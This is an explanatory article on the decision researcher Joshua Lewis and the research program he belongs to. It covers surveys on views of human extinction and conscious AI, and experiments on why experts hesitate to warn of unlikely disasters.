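# Joshua Lewis and the psychology of existential risk

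## Who is Joshua Lewis, and what research program does his work belong to?

Joshua Lewis is a decision researcher and an assistant professor of marketing at New York University's Stern School of Business. Most of his published work concerns consumers, donors and managers. He also studies how people think about disasters that could kill millions or end humanity, nearly always with the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola and often with the legal scholar Christoph Winter. His work on disasters belongs to a research program carried out by an informal circle of co-authors that grew up around the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford.

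Lewis studied economics at the University of Warwick and in 2015 began a doctorate in decision processes at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. He has been interested in how good intentions go astray since at least 2018, when his curriculum vitae listed a working paper with Deborah Small, "Ineffective altruism: giving less when donations do more good" (Lewis, 2018). He wrote his dissertation, *The Psychology of Improvements*, under the decision researcher Joseph Simmons. He had already won a Society for Judgment and Decision Making prize for new investigators when he joined NYU in July 2020. A later curriculum vitae lists his research interests as consumer behavior, consumer judgment under uncertainty, and global catastrophic risk (Lewis, 2025). His NYU Stern profile, *Joshua Lewis*, lists "global risk management" instead of global catastrophic risk and mentions his work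 on whether people neglect unlikely risks.

### Terms and methods

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed half the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, whether or not humanity could recover, so extinction risks are also catastrophic risks.

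Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do:

expected harm = probability × size of the harm

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, the same as the certain loss of 10,000 people. Researchers in this field often compare people's judgments with expected harm to see where they differ. When the harm is extinction, calculating expected harm requires a value judgment about whether to count only the people who die or also the generations who would never live.

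Three methods recur in this research. In an opinion survey, researchers ask people what they believe or value, but the answers don't show how firmly people hold those views. In a scenario study, people read about an imagined situation and say what they would do or think. Researchers change one detail between groups to see whether it affects the answers. In an incentivised game, people's choices determine how much real money they receive, so a careless or self-flattering answer costs them money, though the stakes are a few dollars, far less than in a real catastrophe.

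### From one study to an agenda

The program began with a set of experiments on extinction. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted extinction prevented, but most did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allowed recovery. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), written for a wider audience, the researchers said that attention to existential risk had grown but research on how people think about it had not.

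The field was still small in October 2022. *Attitudes towards Existential Risk*, a guide by the psychologist Maximilian Maier for students looking for a thesis topic, listed nine researchers who had worked on the question, including Lewis, Caviola and Stefan Schubert.

By then Lewis had received money for related work from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and promote the most effective ways of doing good. In April 2021 the fund granted him $45,000 for six months of "academic research into promoting the principles of effective altruism". In their report on the round, *May 2021* (2021), the fund's managers single out his questions about why people avoid projects with a high expected value but a low chance of success, and also mention his hope of building a network of academics in psychology and related fields. Lewis attributes a 2021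 grant of $45,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, but this is almost certainly the same grant.

The grant shows that people committed to effective altruism thought his questions useful and wanted more work on them. It does not make Lewis an employee or spokesman of the movement, and neither he nor the fund says the money was for a particular paper on catastrophe. The grant's subject most closely matches two 2022 pieces he wrote with Caviola and others, one on the traits that predict interest in effective altruism and one on students who would agree with its ideas but had not heard of them. Still, in the same round, the EA Infrastructure Fund paid Schubert $144,072 for a book with Caviola and related research. The field is very small, and funding several people in it to advance a cause could well have influenced which questions they studied, even if it had no effect on the answers.

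The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (November 2024) is the fullest statement of what the group wanted to know. Its seven main authors include Caviola, listed first, Lewis, listed second, and Schubert. The institute uses "global priorities research" to mean work on which of the world's problems deserve scarce resources first. The agenda covers moral values, forecasting, child development and many other topics before it comes to particular dangers. Caviola, Lewis and their co-authors chose dangers that they thought academic psychologists had neglected, so they left out climate change and prejudice.

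On catastrophic risk, they ask whether people overestimate or underestimate the dangers that could permanently curtail humanity's future, and whether the public is more hopeful than experts about risky new technologies. They also ask what people believe about the likelihood and causes of extinction, and who does not think extinction would be bad, and why. Earlier in the agenda, they ask when people "round down to zero", treating a very small probability as zero, which is a question closer to Lewis's training.

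The questions about AI are more varied. Some could be answered with ordinary surveys, such as what the public and AI researchers think of the argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. Others concern errors of judgment that could undermine attempts to make AI systems act as people intend. One possible error is the "curse of knowledge", the habit of assuming that others know what we know, which might lead a developer to expect a system to infer wishes that nobody has told it.

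A separate set of questions covers whether people think a digital being could be sentient, why not if they don't, and whether they would give its interests any moral weight. Later survey work on this topic uses the wider term "subjective experience", meaning the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view, which covers both consciousness and sentience.

According to the agenda, many pivotal moments in humanity's future will depend on human decisions, such as whether to build a dangerous technology or prepare for a pandemic. Psychologists could tell policymakers and philanthropists which decisions people are likely to get wrong, such as risking a catastrophe to win a technological race. They could make the public more aware of common errors, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did with cognitive biases. They could also build tools, such as aids for weighing unlikely risks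 and training to alert scientists to the dangers of their own research.

The agenda contains no evidence that any of these proposals works. Its public-awareness part also combines research on how people think about the long-term future with research on which moral arguments persuade them to prioritize it. The second kind of research is closer to preparing a campaign than to description, so readers who doubt that the long-term future should take priority have reason to keep the two separate. Caviola, Lewis and their co-authors acknowledge that the research could reduce public support for the policies they favor by showing how often people trying to improve the world make mistakes.

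### Is individual psychology the right place to look?

*New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024), which announced the document on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that critical decisions about AI, pandemics and nuclear conflict "depend on human psychology". Within an hour, a commenter, jackva, posted the first objection, calling this claim surprising. Jackva argued that such decisions are made inside institutions, and that most of the variation in their outcomes comes from institutional structure, culture, politics and economics. Jackva would have expected a broader social science agenda, covering questions such as how decisions about advanced technologies are made.

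Caviola replied that social psychology takes those settings into account, and that people's values, beliefs and judgments shape how they deal with institutions and make collective decisions. He gave two examples from his own research, including the study with Lewis on the reputational risk of warning others about a danger. He granted that this was "only one angle".

Jackva answered that the two did not differ much, but thought psychology was a fairly small part of the question. Jackva said that understanding such decisions would take historians, political scientists and economists as well as social psychologists, and that psychology and behavioral science might make up 5 to 20 percent of the effort. Jackva also complained that effective altruists undervalue the social sciences outside economics, and thought this had probably made them late to AI governance.

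No one in the thread discussed jackva's estimate, and jackva gave no basis for it. Caviola's examples do not settle the question either, because evidence that social pressure influences individuals does not show how much of a government's decision originates in their thinking. The case for psychology looks strongest when a judgment can lead to disaster with very few people involved, as when a scientist can publish a dangerous method without asking anyone. It looks weaker for treaties and budgets. Lewis's research on unilateral decisions fits the stronger case, but his research on problems that need many people to cooperate is harder to classify.

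Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, thought improving AI systems' judgment was more urgent and easier than improving people's. That is a fair challenge to the agenda's plans for better human reasoning, but it is less relevant to the questions about why people ignore or court danger.

The same thread helps explain how Lewis, a marketing professor in New York, became second author of an agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The institute's departing director wrote that psychology and economics were only "stubs" there, and that researchers elsewhere did most of the work it supported. The institute's final list of publications marks Caviola, but not Lewis, as staff or a research affiliate.

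### Cambridge, and the link to legal research

The institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Caviola, who had worked there since 2023, now teaches at the University of Cambridge as an assistant professor specializing in the social science of AI. He also leads an initiative there on AI systems that may have minds. The university announced the initiative's launch in the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds*. So work on the agenda's questions about digital sentience continues at Cambridge, but Lewis has worked mostly on other questions.

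Winter connects the program to legal research as co-founder and director of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank that began as the Legal Priorities Project. The project grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, where the idea arose in 2018, and aimed to direct legal scholarship toward the world's most pressing problems. Its research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*, covered artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and the design of institutions. The project later narrowed its focus to AI and took its current name, a history the institute recounts in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*. Like Caviola, Winter teaches at Cambridge.

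Winter, a co-founder of the Legal Priorities Project, co-authored three of Lewis's papers, on warnings, unilateral decisions and collective action. The psychology agenda by Caviola, Lewis and their co-authors cites both the project's own agenda and a survey by Winter and Eric Martínez, another co-founder, on legal protection for sentient AI. The collaboration is between individuals, and Lewis lists no position at the project or its successor.

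### Lewis's papers on catastrophe and AI

Lewis is an author of seven papers on the Global Priorities Institute's closing list. The table combines that list with the fuller notes on the papers' status that Lewis gave in March 2025.

| Paper | Lewis's place among the authors | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *It Only Takes One* (unilateral decisions) | First of four | Working paper |
| *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* | First of six | Under revision for the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* |
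| *Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly* (warnings of unlikely disasters) | Second of three | Under revision for *Nature Climate Change* |
| *Beliefs About the End of Humanity* | Third of four | Listed without a journal |
| *Crying Wolf* (reputation and warnings) | Last of four | Listed without a journal |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Fourth of seven | Listed without a journal |
| *AI Can Outperform Humans in Predicting Correlations Between Personality Items* | Fourth of five | Published in *Communications Psychology* |

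A working paper is one that its authors or their institute release before journal publication. "Under revision" here means that a journal had invited a new version, which is encouraging, but had not accepted the paper. The one paper in the table that had reached a journal tests how well AI models predict the links between personality traits, and is not about catastrophe. Lewis's other journal articles at that date were about consumers, donors, managers and general questions of judgment, and his standing as a published researcher rested on them.

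Caviola is an author on all seven papers. Lewis leads the two on how people act when they face a shared danger, and others lead the opinion surveys and both papers on warnings.

His own list from March 2025 omits *Crying Wolf*, *Beliefs About the End of Humanity* and the paper on AI experience, but it includes three working papers with Caviola that the institute left out. *Chance-Magnitude Conflation* is about people being less willing to reduce a low risk than to reduce a high risk by the same amount. *Predictability Bias* is about the neglect of important consequences that are hard to foresee, and *The Hedging Paradox* is about cases in which reducing a risk itself feels risky.

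## What do surveys show about views of human extinction and conscious AI?

Most people surveyed think human extinction would be bad and want society to do more to prevent it, but they don't consistently prioritize this over problems such as health care and poverty. Most also doubt that today's AI systems are conscious, but accept that later ones might be. The figures depend heavily on how researchers word the question, and some surveys seem to contradict each other.

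### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought losing the last 1 percent would matter more than losing the first 99, because it would also end humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested that prediction in the 2019 experiments that began the program. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the near-extinction toll to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

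A person who counts only deaths should say that the gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction is larger, since it accounts for 80 percent of the deaths. A person who cares most about the lost future should instead choose the gap between near-extinction and extinction, because humanity can recover from near-extinction but not from extinction. The researchers describe this second answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

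Only 23 percent of the British participants and 19 percent of the Americans gave it. The researchers also gave altered versions of the question to other groups:

| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
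| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share, although the American result for sterilization fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilization versions reduce the focus on human deaths, and the reminder prompts people to think about the future.

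The reminder is the best evidence of neglect, because it adds little beyond the fact that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. Among participants who read it, half of the British and 61 percent of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may care more about people who exist than about people who might exist. Participants who read the version with a far better future were told that the future will be wonderful, so a different answer from them need not correct a mistake.

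The researchers also questioned 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter. Of the 28 who answered the follow-up to the original question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that answers to the question reflect a real difference in outlook, but it can't show which outlook is right. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Schubert wrote that lay views on the matter may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about it.

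### How likely and how important do people think extinction is?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which Lewis co-wrote, examines how likely people think human extinction is and how much priority they think preventing it should have. It reports four studies in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 people in total. It first appeared in 2024 as a working paper titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity*.

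In each of the three opinion surveys, 66 to 70 percent of participants said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent among Americans and 15 percent among Chinese participants, but the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. Coleman and colleagues note that 80 experts on extinction risk gave a median estimate of 6 percent in another survey.

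When the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority, the median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Even a 5 percent chance of losing 8 billion people has an expected harm of 400 million deaths, not counting people not yet born. In a separate study, Americans ranking eight social issues put extinction sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

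These answers could be rational. Expected harm measures the size of a risk, but a sensible budget also depends on how far spending can reduce it. In one study, 92 percent of Americans agreed that humanity could reduce extinction risk at least slightly, but the researchers did not ask by how much. A person could accept the 5 percent figure and still put health care first because the benefits of hospitals are much clearer. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they did not rigorously examine how strongly people favor those already alive.

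They then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments:

- **A smaller disaster for comparison.** Some participants first said how likely the death of a whole city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did.
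- **Training in expected value.** Other participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Most passed the practice questions, but neither their thresholds nor their priorities changed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, against 12 percent without training, which made extinction look less urgent by their own standards.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are "relatively fixed". Those priorities seem to resist argument, but they change depending on the question asked. In the first American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In the same sample, 71 percent said the risk would have to be higher than their own estimate before reducing it should be the highest priority, which implies that it should not be. At least a third must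 have given both answers.

The two experiments also used the same scale, from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), to compare extinction with five other issues. The control group averaged +0.54 in January 2023, and a new control group averaged −0.68 two months later. The median American thought preventing extinction received 2 percent of global income and should receive 11 percent. Most likely, people want more spent on preventing extinction but have no settled view of how it ranks against other issues.

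Wording also matters when surveys ask about likelihood. According to a news report by Stephen Beech, the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues found that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans believe the world will end in their lifetime. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people take the end of the world to mean extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilization or even its transformation into a utopia. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the median of 5 percent.

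### What do AI researchers and the public expect of AI minds?

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, including Lewis, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same main questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They counted perceiving as well as feeling as subjective experience, so an AI system that had visual experiences but felt neither pleasure nor pain would qualify.

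Half of the respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by particular dates. These were the median answers:

| Group | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2100, a quarter of the researchers answered 30 percent or less and another quarter 95 percent or more. Still, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, so technical knowledge of AI does not seem to make people much more or less likely to expect conscious AI. Dreksler and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Caviola and Saad of 67 experts in digital minds and related fields, whose median forecast for 2100 was 65 percent.

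The groups differed more over policy. Among researchers, 66 percent opposed a government ban on developing and deploying AI systems with subjective experience, and 15 percent favored one. Among the public, 41 percent opposed a ban and 31 percent favored one, with the rest neutral or unsure. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems now, while 41 percent of researchers were for this and 40 percent against.

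Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people supported regulation to protect humans, AI systems or both. But 59 percent of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

### Do people want legal rights for sentient AI?

The legal scholars Martínez and Winter, whose work the 2024 agenda cites, surveyed 1,061 US adults for *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021). About a third would grant sentient AI legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. That was the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey, which included animals, corporations and people in the far future.

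*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute ran once in 2021 and twice in 2023 with 3,500 US adults in all. In 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Similarly, in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 36 percent of the public agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should have some civil and political rights.

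Milder protections get more support than full legal status. About 76 percent of AIMS respondents agreed that torturing sentient AI is wrong, and 48 percent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample wanted legal protection from harm and mistreatment. Duties were more popular in that sample than either kind of right, with 77 percent saying such an AI system should be accountable for its actions. The low support for full legal status looks reliable, because three teams found it using different questions.

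### Why do surveys disagree about a ban?

Surveys conflict on how much support there is for banning sentient AI. Support for a global ban on developing it was 58 percent in the 2021 AIMS survey, and 62 and 70 percent in the two 2023 surveys. Dreksler and colleagues found that 31 percent of the public favored a government ban in 2024.

Part of the gap comes from the answer options. AIMS respondents chose among three levels of agreement, three of disagreement, and "no opinion", and Anthis and colleagues calculated support among those who expressed an opinion. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral midpoint, which 21 percent of the public chose, and another 7 percent answered "I don't know". Excluding both groups raises support for a ban from 31 to 43 percent, which closes roughly a third of the gap if those who chose the midpoint would have split as the others did.

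The definitions differ as well. AIMS respondents read that sentience means the capacity for experiences "such as happiness and suffering". A ban on creating machines that can suffer has a more obvious moral purpose than a ban on machines that can perceive. About two thirds or more of AIMS respondents also supported each of the bans on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans, so some of the support for banning sentient AI may reflect a general unease about strange technologies.

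The other questions in a survey probably affect the answers too. Support for the same ban was 8 points higher in the second 2023 survey, which dealt more with risks to humans, although Anthis and colleagues say that timing or chance could also explain the rise. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven statements drawn at random from fourteen, some of which proposed milder policies. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, and 31 percent disagreed. A government ban had 31 percent in favor and 41 percent against. Many people seem to want developers not to build such systems but don't want the government to forbid it.

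A tendency to agree with any statement can't explain much of the difference, because both teams asked people whether they agreed with statements. Anthis and colleagues did find signs of this tendency, since 71 percent supported regulation that slows AI development but 37 percent agreed with a reversed statement opposing it. The samples may differ in ways that matter, because Dreksler and colleagues used paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific, while Anthis and colleagues used several commercial panels. Both teams balanced their samples to resemble the US population, but neither could balance them for willingness to take surveys.

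Dreksler and colleagues note that their results conflict with AIMS, but that they also found support for other precautions. The safer conclusion is that majorities in both surveys wanted some regulation of AI. Neither survey is a dependable measure of support for a ban.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious?

Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* that two thirds of the Americans they surveyed thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. Yet when Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT was sentient, only about 10 percent said yes.

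The two findings are compatible. Colombatto and Fleming used a graded scale and counted everyone who chose a point above the lowest, so their two thirds include people who thought consciousness barely possible. The public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey would look similar if counted this way. At least half gave a 5 percent or higher chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, but three quarters put the chance at 25 percent or less. Most people doubt that current systems are conscious, but many of them don't rule it out.

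### Missing answers and missing people

Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely AI subjective experience was by fixed dates, and the other half by which years they thought it would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. In the second half, the median year for 50 percent was 2050 among both researchers and the public. The median year for 90 percent was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The public's 2075 is hard to reconcile with the 60 percent probability that the public gave for 2100 when asked about fixed dates.

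These respondents could not answer "never". In a separate question, a quarter of the public put the chance that AI would never have subjective experience at 70 percent or more. Someone with that view could not accurately name a year when it would be 50 percent likely that AI had subjective experience. The researchers also excluded answers of the year 9999 or later, which some people may have used to mean "never".

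Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made these forecasts too early and less reliable. But when they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the year at which the forecast reached 50 percent did not differ significantly between the two formats. The distortion seems worst for the 90 percent forecasts, and the fixed-date figures are better to quote.

Offering "never" as an answer does not completely solve the problem. In the AIMS survey, 10 percent said AI would never be sentient when asked how many years it would take, but 24 percent said no when asked whether AI could ever be sentient, with "not sure" as an option. Many people evidently lack a firm opinion, and the options they are given influence their answers. Dreksler and colleagues make a similar point about how little respondents had thought about the subject, and advise readers to treat the forecasts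 as evidence of attitudes, not as predictions about technology.

The survey invitations for AI researchers reached 9,407 people who had published at leading AI venues, but only 6.2 percent took part. The emails mentioned AI but not consciousness, and participants received the equivalent of $50, so a special interest in AI minds probably did not drive the response. Those who took part may still differ from those who did not. Most respondents worked or studied at universities, and only 17.5 percent worked in industry. Dreksler and colleagues suggest surveying the developers of the most advanced systems separately.

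### Where does opinion stand now?

The evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. Coleman and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 but surveyed people between July 2022 and March 2024. Dreksler and colleagues' data date from May 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. At that time, 68 percent of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, and 61 percent thought the same of a fair judge. As AI systems take on such work, people who held that view must either conclude that the systems have subjective experience or revise their view of what the work requires.

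In the more recent experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ali Ladak (a co-author of the AIMS paper) and Caviola asked 3,455 participants to imagine future AI systems that looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants credited even the most advanced systems with about as much consciousness as an ant, and far less than a chimpanzee.

This seems to conflict with the public's median forecast of 60 percent for 2100, but Dreksler and colleagues asked whether any AI system would have subjective experience, not how much it would have. A system with an ant's mind would count if ants experience anything.

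Participants gave higher ratings when they formed an emotional connection with the system, when experts said it was conscious, or when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Ratings rose most when a human gradually became an AI system and kept their memories. Ratings of the more advanced systems varied widely, with many participants giving very low scores and others very high ones.

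## Why might people keep quiet about an unlikely disaster?

Someone who warns of an unlikely disaster will probably look wrong afterwards, because the disaster will probably not happen. Experiments by Lewis and his colleagues suggest that fear of being blamed for this makes people less eager to warn under their own names. It is much less clear how often this fear silences experts who know of a real danger.

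Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, report these experiments, ten studies with 5,342 participants in all.

### How can a sound warning look like a mistake?

Suppose an expert correctly judges that a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening. On average, no disaster will follow 19 of every 20 such warnings, and the public will have paid for precautions it turned out not to need. Many people will then show outcome bias, judging the warning by what happened instead of by what the expert knew at the time. An expert who foresees this expects to look alarmist and be blamed for the waste, and may therefore say nothing, even when a warning is well worth its cost.

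A bet on a die has the same structure. Suppose it pays $10 if a four comes up and costs $1 otherwise. The player loses five times out of six but gains 83 cents a roll on average, so taking the bet is right even if the next roll loses. With a disaster warning, the expert recommends the bet but the public risks the money, so the public can blame the expert when the bet loses.

Warning of a likely disaster is safer than warning of an unlikely one, because the warner will probably be proved right. Lewis studied a related habit in an earlier article with Simmons, *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), which is about people who incur costs, sometimes needlessly, to achieve outcomes that are already likely.

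### Are people readier to warn anonymously?

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5 percent chance that a new virus would emerge within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people and do billions of dollars of economic damage. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged.

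The vaccine looks like a good buy. If the virus would kill two million people, a 5 percent chance of it means 100,000 expected deaths, so the vaccine costs $100,000 per expected death prevented.

The researchers told half the participants that the public would know who had given the warning, and the other half that their names would stay secret. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

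Only anonymity differed between the groups, so this is good evidence that reputation matters. But the public group's average of 4.56 is above the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant leaned toward warning even in public, though less strongly than in private.

The anonymous group's average was also well below 7, so something other than reputation must have held some people back. They may have doubted that the vaccine was worth $10 billion. They may also have been unwilling to frighten people, a worry that anonymity would not remove. *Why are people so scared of causing fear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses this motive and describes a friend of the author who believed that a deadly virus was spreading but was uneasy about an Uber driver hearing about it.

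### Is the fear greater when the disaster is unlikely?

Three further experiments compared an unlikely, severe danger with a likely, milder one. In one of them, 539 Americans imagined that they were about to warn society of a storm. Some read that it had a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99 percent chance of killing one million. The expected harm was almost the same:

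1% × 100 million = 1,000,000 deaths

99% × 1 million = 990,000 deaths

Participants rated how willing they would be to pay a quarter of their monthly income to give their warning anonymously instead of under their own names.

In another experiment, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue. The threat was either a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. They would alert the public in a newspaper article and could choose whether to sign it.

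In the third experiment, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning society and the government about risks from advanced AI over the next five years. One risk was unlikely but severe, the other likely but moderate, and the two counted as equally important to prepare for.

| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, milder danger |
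|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| US public | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Local policymakers | Signing or anonymity (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Caviola and colleagues report that policymakers favored anonymity more for the unlikely danger, although the policymakers' row seems to show the opposite. The high end of that scale must therefore stand for signing the article, which would mean that policymakers leaned toward using their own names in both cases, but slightly less so when the danger was unlikely.

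The researchers also ran the storm experiment in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants. The Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and they were especially concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that a more collectivist culture may make people care more about what others think of them, but they did not test this explanation.

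Probability and severity changed together in these comparisons, so the results can't show which of them made people more fearful. Someone who announces a storm that could kill 100 million people might dread the attention or the panic, however likely the storm is. Testing all four combinations of high and low probability with high and low severity would separate the two effects. The researchers varied both to keep the expected harm equal, which rules out the possibility that people simply thought one danger mattered less.

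The other weakness is that none of the three experiments measured whether people kept quiet. The storm participants and the policymakers chose only whether to attach their names to a warning that they would give either way. The AI researchers rated their worry about criticism, but a researcher may worry and still speak.

### Do observers blame warners who turn out wrong?

The fear has some basis. In a later study, people judged a decision to warn less justifiable when the danger did not occur than when it did. Caviola and colleagues found the same outcome bias among judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess what a person could reasonably have known when acting.

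Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a non-event is evidence that the warner misjudged the danger, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose a warner says a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening, and a listener thinks the warner is equally likely to be right or to have imagined the danger. If nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50 percent to just under 49 percent. It should fall much further if the warner had said the chance was 99 percent.

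### Would people behave this way in real life?

None of these participants had a real danger to report or real money to lose when they were asked about giving up a quarter of their monthly income. People also like to think of themselves as brave, so they may overstate how willing they would be to warn others. This should affect the public and anonymous groups about equally, which makes the gap between them more trustworthy than either average. The gap may be a different size in real life, because the virus scenario left out both the risk that a whistleblower loses a job and the chance that an expert who raises an alarm wins attention and funding.

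Working scientists describe similar pressures. In a passage about unlikely but extreme warming on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog (Curry, 2014), the writer argues that scientists have a professional duty to discuss the whole range of outcomes, even though doing so exposes them to charges of alarmism. The writer also gives a reason for scientists to stay silent, which is to save their credibility for a day when it is critical to avoiding disaster. This motive is more respectable than fear of embarrassment, but an experiment that measures concern about blame could easily confuse the two.

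Experts may also hold back for reasons unrelated to blame. In *Communication in the shadow of catastrophe*, Szalay and Deimen (2021) built a mathematical model in which people choose what to reveal with their own interests in mind. In the model, less information gets through when extreme events become more likely, and delegating the decision can then work better than relying on communication. If real institutions work this way, protecting the reputations of people who give warnings would solve only part of the problem.

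### What might make warning easier?

Caviola and colleagues favor anonymous warning systems, in which an institution would publish experts' risk estimates, arguments, evidence and qualifications, and perhaps the type of organization they work for, but not their names. The virus study supports the idea, since anonymity made participants more willing to warn. But they were guaranteed that decision-makers would listen, and no such guarantee is possible in a real system. Listeners may trust an anonymous expert less, and in a small field they may guess who it is.

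Another proposal is to ask experts regularly for every risk they see, including unlikely and speculative ones. An expert who answers a routine request has less reason to fear looking alarmist. None of the ten studies tested this, but it fits with *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, which argues that decision-makers can make candor easier if they understand why scientists are reluctant to share their uncertainty.

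Participants in one study were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the danger. If anyone can see the asteroid an astronomer warns about, nobody has to rely on the astronomer's private judgment, so observers have less reason to blame the astronomer if it misses. There is no such evidence for many of the dangers that interest this group. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI or an engineered virus often depend on expert judgment and long chains of argument, and Caviola and colleagues found people most reluctant to warn in such cases.

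People were also much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale danger if others had already done so. A person who warns alone takes all the blame, which resembles responsibility aversion, the reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad result. So the first warning is the hardest to give, and also the most useful because it makes the next one easier.

Caviola and colleagues used a computer simulation to show how a few early warnings can set off a cascade. The people who think the danger most likely, or who care least about their reputations, speak first, and their warnings make speaking less risky for everyone else. In a group of five experts, one might be willing to warn alone, another once one person has warned, a third once two have, and so on. All five would then speak, but without the first expert, the other four would stay quiet.

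A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions but can't establish whether experts behave that way. A cascade could spread a mistake, because it starts with the people who are most alarmed or least worried about being wrong. Listeners who hear five experts may think they have five independent judgments, when some of the five spoke only because it had become safe. With a joint letter, nobody has to go first, since everyone signs together. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development.

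### Does stating a low probability help?

Someone warning of a danger can also say that it is unlikely but worth addressing. In another *Crying wolf* study, when a danger did not happen, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the warner had said how likely it was.

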